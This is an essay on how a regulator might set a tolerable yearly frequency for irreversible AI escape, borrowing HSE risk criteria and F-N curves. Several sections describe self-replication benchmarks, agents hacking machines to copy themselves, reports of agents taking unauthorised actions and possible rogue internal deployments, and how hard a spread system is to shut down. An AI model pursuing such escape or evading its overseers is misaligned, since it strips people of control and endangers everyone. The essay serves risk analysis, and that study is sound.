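# Tolerable frequency targets for irreversible AI escape

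## What would a target frequency for AI escape measure?

A tolerable frequency is the highest rate, usually per year, that a regulator or an operator will accept for a specified accident. Engineers design chemical plants, dams and nuclear power stations to such rates. Regulators choose these rates with tools such as the F-N curve (a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people) and the ALARP principle (operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable"). A similar target for artificial intelligence would limit how often an AI system may permanently escape its operator's control. Before anyone can argue over the right number, they need to settle which events count as an escape and whether to count them per year, per company or per run of a model.

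### Frequency and probability in a petrol tank

Suppose a tank fills with petrol from a pipeline, and operators watch a level gauge to know when to stop. Occasionally the gauge sticks. This failure is the initiating event, which starts the accident sequence. A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from escalating, and this tank has two. In the first, a sensor sounds an alarm and an operator should then close the valve by hand. In the second, a sensor higher up closes the valve automatically. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the accident sequence reaches it.

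Suppose the gauge sticks once in ten years, the alarm and its operator fail one time in ten, and the automatic valve fails one time in a hundred. (These numbers are invented.) The tank then overflows with a frequency of

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years.

The 0.1 per year is a frequency, so it has a unit and can be larger than one, since a bad gauge might stick five times a year. The other two factors are probabilities, which have no unit and never exceed one. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate f, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft), so over a working life of 40 years this tank has about a 0.4 per cent chance of overflowing. "Once in 10,000 years" also describes a country with 10,000 such tanks and, on average, one overflow a year, so it does not guarantee that any one tank will go 10,000 years without overflowing.

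Risk combines frequency with consequence. Two tanks that overflow equally often pose very different risks if one stands in a desert and the other beside a housing estate.

The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several barriers at once, violates this assumption. If both sensors depend on a power supply that is dead 1 per cent of the time, they fail together at least once in a hundred demands, rather than once in a thousand as calculated above. The overflow frequency is then at least ten times higher than the engineer calculated.

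### Breach, escape, catastrophe

People use "escape" and "loss of control" for at least three events, and a target for one is not a target for the others.

A *containment breach* happens when an AI system reaches something outside the environment its operator confined it to. The operator may still be able to stop the system and reverse what it did. In 2026, for instance, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported. An *irreversible escape* happens when a system runs outside its operator's control and nobody can recall it or shut it down any longer. *Catastrophe* is the harm that may follow, at worst human extinction.

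The events form a chain:

escape frequency = breach frequency × P(not recalled, given breach)

extinction frequency = escape frequency × P(extinction, given escape)

If there are ten breaches a year, one breach in 10,000 leaves the system beyond recall, and one such escape in ten kills everyone, then the escape frequency is 0.001 per year and the extinction frequency is 0.0001 per year. These inputs are again invented, and the calculation has the same structure as the tank example. Network isolation reduces the breach frequency, while monitoring and an emergency stop reduce the chance that nobody recalls the system after a breach.

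That second factor is an average over breaches that have little in common. Suppose developers suffer 100 breaches a year. In 99 of them, a weak agent reaches a website it should not have, and the chance that nobody can recall it is one in a million. In the remaining breach, a far more capable system copies itself out, and the chance is one in a hundred. The escape frequency is 99 × 0.000001 + 1 × 0.01, or about 0.0101 per year, and the one capable system accounts for 99 per cent of it. Preventing all the other breaches would reduce the escape frequency by only about 1 per cent. A long run of harmless breaches is therefore weak evidence about this factor, unless someone sorts them by what the system could have done next.

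### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions do not separate these events clearly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably already fits a model that cheats on a test. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments back, does not fit that case because it required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

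Both readings come from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who proposed a graded scale to replace them. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic damage standing in for both. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarises the resulting degrees:

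- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the damage that US agencies treat as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues set this line at about $1.4 billion.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The scale is useful for telling a nuisance from an emergency, but it works poorly at the point in the chain where an escape target would apply. A system that nobody can shut down but that does only modest harm is very persistent and not very severe, and none of the three degrees describes it. This is because Stix and colleagues lacked separate data on persistence and used the same dollar estimate on both axes, so all 12 scenarios lie along one diagonal. They considered persistence and severity close enough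 to equivalent for those scenarios, but an escape target depends on the difference between them.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a taxonomy that separates these two cases. An irreversible escape belongs to the second, where regaining control is impossible. Gruetzemacher writes that such losses "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe", though he expects them to lock in a worse future indefinitely. Level 5, the highest level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describes a similar case, in which corrective measures are ineffective.

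All such wording is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe impossibility. An investigator can establish that a system is still running a month or a year after the operator tried to stop it, so a usable target would have to name the period.

### What would put a system beyond recall

A model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Recalling it means stopping every running copy and deleting or securing every stored one. This becomes hard when copies sit on unidentified hardware, when the system can get money or computing power to replace what it loses, and when no authority can search or switch off every machine that might hold a copy.

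An escape is much harder to reverse when there are more copies to find. If searchers find each copy with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, they find every copy 90 per cent of the time when there are ten, 37 per cent of the time when there are a hundred, and about once in 23,000 attempts when there are a thousand. Real searches are not independent, since one shared signature in network traffic could expose every copy and one good hiding place could protect many, so this calculation only illustrates why delay makes an escape harder to reverse.

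Stopping the activity is also not enough. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which cuts a system off from data centres, networks, power and whatever else it needs to operate, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before those services are restored. A contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and if the authorities restore the network before removing them, the threat returns.

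#### Can current systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the component skills of self-replication with its RepliBench benchmark, which has 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The tasks cover four things a self-replicating system would need to do: obtain resources, extract its weights, run them on new machines, and keep running there. In 2025 AISI judged that the five models it had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication. They could rent cloud machines, write self-propagating programs and extract weights from behind simple security, but they struggled with service providers' identity checks on customers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that by the third quarter of that year the best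 models were good at obtaining compute and money but still weak at replicating onto machines and keeping access to them. All of these tests took place in simplified, controlled environments.

RepliBench results are better evidence that a model cannot replicate on its own than that it can. A model that fails the component tasks probably cannot, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could manage the entire sequence.

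Tests of the entire sequence now exist, but their results depend on what they count as self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, defines it as creating a separate, running copy with equivalent function. Eight models succeeded on 65 per cent of the model-task pairs, but copying a file on the same machine counts as success. *SOCK* describes copying to a second machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk.

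In May 2026 Palisade Research published a harder test. An agent had to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application, take credentials from it, and start a working copy of a model there. The copy could then attack the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a success rate of 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against around 5 per cent for Opus 4, a model from May 2025.

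That is a very steep rise, but 81 per cent is far from an estimate of P(not recalled, given breach). Closed models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, a family of models with public weights. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but succeeded in only 6 to 33 per cent of attempts. The researchers instructed the agents to replicate, so the test measured ability rather than inclination. They had also deliberately made the target machines vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out. Above all, a copy counts as an escape only if nobody manages to remove it.

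The best evidence on that half is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies monitored them. It asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR as adding that the agents could not have hidden a deployment "of significant scale" from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

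I think this suggests a low value for the second factor in early 2026, but I have large reservations. METR's finding concerns big deployments and companies that are already looking. A rogue deployment may also never leave the company's own computers, where recall is easiest. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, and could redact what they had disclosed. The assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

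#### Can anyone stop a system that has spread?

The prospects for countering a rogue AI look much worse once copies of it are running worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

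Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations operate the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into network addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 active or planned submarine cables, satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to find its copies without the internet.

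The last is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or delete it where they find it. These programs do not exist yet and might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. He excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his finding applies to the late stage of an escape, while METR's applies to the early stage. Together, these findings suggest that P(not recalled, given breach) depends mostly on how much time passes before someone notices and acts. Identifying the attacker may take up some of that time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* had participants play a US security committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

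A government might be able to end an escape but decline to, because the most severe measures on Gruetzemacher's scale include shutting down power and production, with catastrophic collateral damage. If the target is about systems that in fact stay out, it should count such an escape too.

### Per run, per developer, per year

"One in a million" is not yet a target. It needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change its meaning by a factor of a million. Let a run be one session in which an agent works on a task from start to finish. Suppose that a developer starts 100,000 runs a year with systems capable enough to matter, and that ten such developers exist. The same figure then gives the following escape frequencies, depending on the unit in which someone states it:

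| One in a million, stated as | Per run | Per developer-year | Per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| per developer-year | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| per year worldwide | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

On these assumptions, a company that kept its risk to one in a million per run would expect an escape every ten years, and we would expect one every year worldwide. The number of runs is my assumption, and the expected frequency is proportional to it. If usage grows tenfold, the worldwide frequency can grow tenfold without any company exceeding its limit per run. A limit per run also treats a five-minute job and a month of unattended work as the same exposure.

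A worldwide limit is the one that matches what people care about, since everyone shares the consequences of an escape. But no developer can meet it alone, so somebody has to divide it among the developers, and divide it again when a new one arrives.

Runs of the same model are not independent, because they share its flaws. This changes the chance of at least one escape, even though the expected number still adds up across runs in the same way. If escapes average one a year and runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63 per cent. If escapes instead come in bursts of ten because every copy has the same weakness, the same average means a burst once a decade on average, and the yearly chance is about 10 per cent. For an event that nobody can undo, the first occurrence matters most, so the target should specify whether it limits the number of escapes or the number of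 occasions on which escapes happen.

The rate also changes over time. Apollo Research compares each change in a system's capabilities, permissions or place of use to another roll of the dice. A yearly frequency for AI describes this year's systems, so it goes out of date much sooner than the figure for a petrol tank.

### Why aim at escape and not at extinction

A target for extinction would address the harm directly, but it would depend on the last factor in the chain, P(extinction, given escape), which has no record of past cases. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that wiping out humanity would not be easy even for an AI. Four of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected end in extinction, but this is a count of what people have written, and they give no probabilities. They also note that extinction may be over-represented because its harm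 is so simple to calculate.

Suppose a regulator allows an extinction frequency of one in a million per year. A developer who puts the chance that an escape causes extinction at one in ten would be allowed one escape every 100,000 years, while one who puts it at one in a thousand would be allowed one every 1,000 years. Both could claim compliance while running very different laboratories, because they disagree about a probability that no test can settle. A target for escape frequency doesn't depend on that probability. It also concerns things a developer can work on and partly measure, such as how often systems get past their confinement, how quickly staff notice, and how long a shutdown takes.

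Whoever sets an escape target must still assume some probability that an escaped model would kill everyone. That probability is disputed, and the target does not show which value they chose. If models become ten times more likely to kill everyone once they escape, an unchanged target permits ten times the extinction risk.

An escape target also leaves out harm that involves no escape. A system can do great damage in the hours before its operator recalls it. Gruetzemacher describes societies that come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot collectively decide to switch it off, even though no system has breached containment. Escapes are also harder to count than petrol tank overflows, which leave petrol on the ground. A dormant copy on a rented server may leave no trace that anyone is looking for, so a developer with no known escapes cannot be sure that the true number is zero.

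## How do hazardous industries decide how rare a disaster must be?

Regulators usually limit both the risk that a hazard poses to any one person and the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces safety law in most workplaces, publishes its reasoning about both. HSE first set out its method in the 1988 first edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that it state openly which risks it considered tolerable. HSE later extended the method to every hazard it regulates, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

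### The three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions:

- *Unacceptable*: HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going.
- *Tolerable*: the activity may continue if the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically.
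- *Broadly acceptable*: the risk is about as small as those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society as a whole will live with it to get certain benefits, as long as someone is controlling it properly. This does not mean the risk is "acceptable", and some of the people who bear it may still object.

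For one person's yearly risk of death, HSE draws the boundaries here:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The stricter upper limit protects people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The calculations usually assume a hypothetical person, such as someone who spends the whole year in the nearest house.

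Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died in accidents at work. HSE says the limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. Most decisions therefore concern risks in the tolerable region, where the outcome depends on what "reasonably practicable" means.

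### The gross disproportion test

The English Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that it could not reasonably support every roadway. The court held that "reasonably practicable" demands less than "physically possible". An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if it can prove that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE refers to the judgment in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances.

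An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a precaution as soon as it costs more than it is worth. The gross disproportion test tilts the comparison towards safety, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives inspectors a rough idea of how far. They divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then compare the result with the "value of preventing a fatality", which HSE put at about £1 million in 2001. This is not the price of a life. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The comparison gives a proportion factor:

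proportion factor = (cost of the measure ÷ deaths prevented) ÷ value of preventing a fatality

Suppose that a new shut-off valve costs £2 million and lasts 30 years. It reduces the frequency of an explosion that would kill 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. The valve then prevents

20 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 30 = 0.54 deaths

on average over its life, at a cost of about £3.7 million per death prevented. The proportion factor is 3.7.

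Whether the operator must buy the valve depends on how dangerous the site already is. Near the broadly acceptable region, HSE requires an operator to act only if the factor is below about 1 or 2, so this operator could probably refuse. At the boundary with the unacceptable region, the threshold is at least 10, and the operator would have to install the valve. HSE leaves everything in between to professional judgement and has never defined "gross" exactly.

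Operators may count installation, upkeep and lost production as costs of a safety measure, but they have to subtract any savings it brings. They cannot argue that they are unable to afford it. HSE also warns inspectors that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a disproportion factor of 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1. If serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out, HSE applies the precautionary principle, so not knowing the size of the risk does not help an operator avoid the measure.

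### Good practice as the minimum

Operators often don't have to do this arithmetic. HSE expects them to start with good practice, meaning the precautions in official codes, recognised engineering standards and agreed industry guidance. They must adopt these precautions, such as fitting a standard alarm, even if they calculate that the risk is already low. HSE assumes that whoever formally adopted the practice already balanced cost and risk correctly. In HSE's experience, good practice is enough to control the risk in most cases.

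Where good practice isn't enough, HSE says the operator has to answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists the further measures and adopts every one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The operator can't choose a cheaper but less protective option if a better one is reasonably practicable. Good practice also changes as technology improves, so a site that was safe enough ten years ago may not be now. A new industry that has no established good practice must rely much more on risk assessment.

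The method combines three ways of deciding, each of which gives poor results alone. A fixed limit on everyone's risk can force huge spending on unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough activity could expose a few people to almost any danger. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology would, in HSE's example, make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. HSE uses a fixed limit for the highest risks, cost comparisons below that limit, and good practice throughout. It adds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

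### How to draw an F-N curve

The limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die together. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that two events can pose the same individual risk even though one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100. As consultants to hazardous industries, they often see companies try to correct for this by dividing the individual limit by the number of people exposed. This is a mistake because the limit on each person's risk stays the same however many others share it. Societal risk, the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills, needs its own criterion.

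An F-N curve shows this relation. Suppose that a chemical site could suffer four kinds of accident, with these invented numbers:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident per year | F(N): frequency of N or more deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | 2 | 0.001 | 0.00126 |
| Gas explosion | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.00026 |
| Small toxic release | 60 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| Large toxic release | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

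To fill in the last column, the analyst starts with the frequency of the worst accident and adds the frequency of each less deadly accident in turn. Only the two toxic releases kill 60 or more people, so F(60) is 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.00006 per year. The analyst then plots F against N, usually on logarithmic scales because both quantities vary widely. The curve descends to the right in steps, one at each death toll.

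A regulator can then draw a criterion line on the same graph and object to any curve that rises above it. Most such lines have the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

where C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line that falls with slope a. (Engineers often write the slope as −a, because the line goes down.)

If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The number of deaths times the permitted frequency then always equals C, so any single accident on the line causes the same average number of deaths per year. If a = 2, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer. The regulator then permits fewer deaths per year on average from large accidents than from small ones, which is why a slope steeper than 1 expresses aversion to large accidents.

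HSE gives only one point: it considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Its guide for inspectors extends this point into a line with slope 1, which gives C = 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01. The imaginary site above stays below the line because its frequency at 60 deaths is 0.00006 per year, and the limit there is about 0.00017.

The line can be much stricter than the limit on individual risk. If a plant had one explosion every 10,000 years, and it killed all 5,000 neighbours, each neighbour's yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, just within HSE's limit for the public. But the line allows such an explosion only once in 500,000 years.

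### Should large accidents count for more?

Many people feel that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. A large accident may also do harm beyond the deaths, for example by destroying a community or an industry. A steep slope is a simple way to allow for this, but it gives extremely heavy weight to the largest accidents.

Høj calculates these weights in *F-N Criterion lines*, starting with a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death in an accident that kills one person. With slope 1, the value per death stays at 7 million francs however many people die. With slope 2, it rises to 700 million francs in an accident that kills 100 people and 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. An accident that kills 1,000 would have to cause nearly 7 trillion francs of indirect harm to justify that weight. With slope 3, the indirect harm would have to be about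 7,000 trillion francs, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect harm of large accidents directly instead of including it implicitly in the slope.

The evidence about public attitudes does not clearly support steep slopes either. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, describes two reviews for HSE, where he worked. One found little evidence that society objects to multiple deaths as such. People react more strongly to accidents they dread, that seem to warn of further danger, or for which they can blame a company or the government. The other found some support for letting aversion to large accidents influence decisions, but the balance of opinion was against building it into numerical risk estimates. These findings concern accidents of the size industry has had, so they show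 little about losses thousands of times larger.

### Criteria in different countries

Regulators have chosen very different lines. The table gives the highest frequency each line allows for accidents of four sizes. The HSE row uses the extension with slope 1.

| Criterion | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, hazardous sites | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
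| Netherlands, hazardous sites | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Hong Kong, hazardous sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Australia, existing dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The strictest criterion is 100 times stricter than the most lenient at ten deaths and a million times stricter at 10,000 deaths. The criteria differ far more for disasters that have hardly ever happened than for those with a track record.

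The Dutch criterion is F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N² for accidents that kill ten or more people. The imaginary chemical site is well within HSE's line, but it exceeds the Dutch one by a factor of 26 at ten deaths and 900 at 300 deaths. Dutch authorities treat the line as a guide value, so they may approve a site above it if they justify the decision.

Hong Kong's line has slope 1 and is ten times lower than HSE's. At 1,000 deaths it drops vertically from one in a million to one in a billion a year. This cut-off has proved very stringent. In a crowded city, a leak might well kill more than 1,000 people if the wind carried it towards a full building, and the operator would have to show that all such accidents together happen less than once in a billion years. An accident with 1,001 deaths has to be about a thousand times rarer than one with 999, although it is hardly any worse.

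The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) instead uses a line for existing dams that has slope 1 up to 100 deaths and is flat beyond that, at 1 in 100,000 per year. For new dams, the flat part is at 1 in a million per year. ANCOLD flattens the line because dam engineers cannot credibly assure a lower frequency with current knowledge, not because it considers a disaster with 10,000 deaths no worse than one with 100. HSE cautions that its own figure may not be valid for a burst dam, because it derived the figure for industrial sites.

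In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that limit reactor risk relative to other risks, instead of using an F-N line. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death from other causes, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying from cancer. If about 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the first goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million per year.

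Deaths from a reactor accident depend on the weather, the evacuation and much else outside the plant, so the Commission's staff normally use limits on earlier events in the accident sequence. Damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000. A target for AI escape would likewise limit an event that comes before the harm itself.

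### Where the numbers came from

No regulator derived its limit from a theory of how much risk is right. HSE's figure of 50 deaths comes from one political decision about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived beside oil and gas installations that would have been expensive to move. HSE estimated the risk, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that after improvements the risk was just tolerable. HSE then took this as the level of risk society had accepted at Canvey and applied it to other major industrial sites.

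Other limits are based on comparisons with familiar dangers. HSE defends its one-in-a-million boundary by noting that a person's yearly risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so the added risk is tiny. The US nuclear goals make a similar comparison explicit with their 0.1 per cent limit. Such comparisons are persuasive for risks to individuals, because everyone already lives with some background risk of death. It is harder to find a familiar risk comparable to a single accident that kills 10,000 people.

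Cost also influences the limits. According to a list compiled by the Australian Geomechanics Society (2007), ANCOLD accepts a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for the person most exposed to an existing dam, but only 1 in 100,000 for a new one, because it is cheaper to build safety in than to add it later. The Society's own landslide guidelines and Hong Kong's use the same two limits. HSE reasons similarly about new housing near chemical plants. Refusing permission for a house costs little compared with rebuilding a plant, so HSE advises against most new homes where the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its general limit for the public.

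HSE describes the boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation". Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department similarly writes of landslides that setting risk criteria is "by no means a scientific matter alone" (CEDD, 2025). A regulator can still check the numbers against other risks and defend them in public, so they are not arbitrary, but their authority comes from the process that produced them. A new industry that copies the number without going through the process adopts a decision that other people made about a different danger.

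### How regulators used the criteria in practice

HSE applies its societal criterion less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. O'Donnell reports that when HSE estimated the risk around some 1,400 major-hazard sites in Britain, about 50 exceeded the limit of 50 casualties once in 5,000 years. HSE left them open, began a public consultation in 2007, and then tested ways to limit new building nearby, in trials covering seven sites in three local authority areas.

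The withdrawn guide for inspectors labels the top region for societal risk "highly uncomfortable" instead of intolerable, and says that HSE did not then enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones as old plant wore out. Under the firmer guide still on HSE's website, inspectors should consider individual and societal risk separately, and an operator must adopt a measure if either one shows it to be reasonably practicable.

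Neither set of limits is law, but Stanley and colleagues write that industry has accepted them for many years, and that companies with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. The limits cover all the hazards on a site together, so a company that studies one accident at a time must first divide the allowance among the hazards. Setting the resulting target too leniently leaves the plant with too little protection, while an overly strict target leads the company to buy safety systems it does not need.

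### The case against criterion lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, and that regulators should instead minimise the average harm from accidents.

The unreasonable decisions arise because only one point on the curve matters, namely the point where it comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Take HSE's line, F(N) = 0.01 / N, and two sites that just touch it. The first can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, so it causes 0.01 deaths per year on average. The curve of the second site touches the line at every whole number from 1 to 1,000. Its average is the sum of F(N) over all values of N, because an accident with n deaths counts once in each of the first n terms:

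0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths per year.

Both sites exactly meet the limit for tolerable risk, but the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average. Høj uses the same pair of figures to argue against criterion lines.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator judges two systems separately and then together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a lenient limit of 1 / N for each system, to keep the arithmetic easy. System A has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and System B has one that kills 100 people with a frequency of 0.01 per year, so each is exactly at its limit.

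If the regulator instead treats the two systems as one and doubles the allowance to 2 / N, the combined system has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2. It has 0.01 a year with 100 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.02. The combined system therefore uses at most 55 per cent of its allowance, though neither system has become safer.

This can change whether the plants pass. If both accidents become one and a half times as frequent, each system exceeds its own limit by 50 per cent, but together they use only 82.5 per cent of the joint allowance and pass. A company could therefore get two intolerable plants accepted by submitting them as one system. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 1 / N for the combined system, the original two plants would pass separately but fail together, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

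A limit on average deaths avoids the problem. Systems A and B each cause an average of one death per year and together they cause two, so the allowances add up in the same way as the risks. Regulators who want to be stricter about large accidents can give more weight to deaths in them and limit the weighted average, which is also consistent. One of the guidelines used by the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams, is an average of 0.001 deaths per year for each dam.

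Defenders of criterion lines answer that regulators use them for screening. O'Donnell proposes that the position of a site's curve should guide HSE's initial advice, before HSE weighs other considerations. HSE calls its figures "guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and an operator below the line still has to reduce the risk until further measures are grossly disproportionate. The curve also distinguishes between risks that have the same average. An average of 0.01 deaths per year could mean one death every century or 1,000 deaths at once every 100,000 years, and an operator would guard against these in very different ways.

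The reply is convincing as long as somebody examines the whole curve after comparing it with the line, but not if an authority treats the line as a pass mark, because then nothing corrects the error. HSE has conceded part of the point. In its withdrawn guide, it keeps the line as a reference but tells inspectors to use average deaths when they judge whether an operator has done enough.

Evans and Verlander's objection also depends on the accidents being of different sizes. If system B's accident killed 10 people, like system A's, and happened equally often, the two systems would use exactly 100 per cent of their joint allowance and there would be no inconsistency. For a hazard with one dominant outcome, a criterion line reduces to a single maximum frequency, and the argument is then about the values of C and a.

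## What do the industrial criteria give when everyone could die?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, and each industrial criterion sets a single maximum frequency for that death toll. These maximums range from once in 10,000 years to once in 69 billion trillion years. They are extrapolations, because regulators wrote the criteria for chemical plants, reactors and dams.

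### The limits at 8.3 billion deaths

A criterion line has the form F(N) ≤ C / N^a, so the calculation is short. For the British line, with C = 0.01 and slope 1, it is

0.01 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² per year,

or once in 830 billion years, which is about 60 times the age of the universe. For the Dutch line, with C = 0.001 and slope 2, it is

0.001 ÷ (8.3 billion)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year.

Limits on individual risk work differently. Stanley and colleagues calculate one person's risk from an accident as

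individual risk = (N × F) ÷ number of people exposed.

If an accident kills everyone exposed to it, N equals the number of people exposed and the individual risk equals F. An extinction frequency of one in a million per year therefore gives every person on Earth a one in a million risk of dying from it each year, so a limit on individual risk applies unchanged to the frequency of extinction.

| Criterion | Limit on extinction, per year | Average deaths per year at that limit |
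|---|---|---|
| Britain, individual risk, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 |
| Australia, existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| Britain, individual risk, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 8,300 |
| US reactor goal for sudden death | 1 in 2 million | 4,150 |
| Hong Kong, cut-off above 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 8.3 |
| Britain, F-N line with slope 1 | 1 in 830 billion | 0.01 |
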